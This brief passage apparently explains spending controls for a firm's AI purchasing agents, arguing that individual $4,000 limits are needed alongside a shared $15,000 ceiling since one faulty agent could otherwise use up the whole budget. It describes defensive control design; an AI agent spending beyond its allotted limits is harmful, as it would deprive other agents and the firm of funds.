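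One faulty agent could also use up the whole ceiling and stop the others from buying what they need, so the firm still needs the individual limits. If each agent has a $4,000 limit, it would take four faulty agents to use up the $15,000 ceiling.
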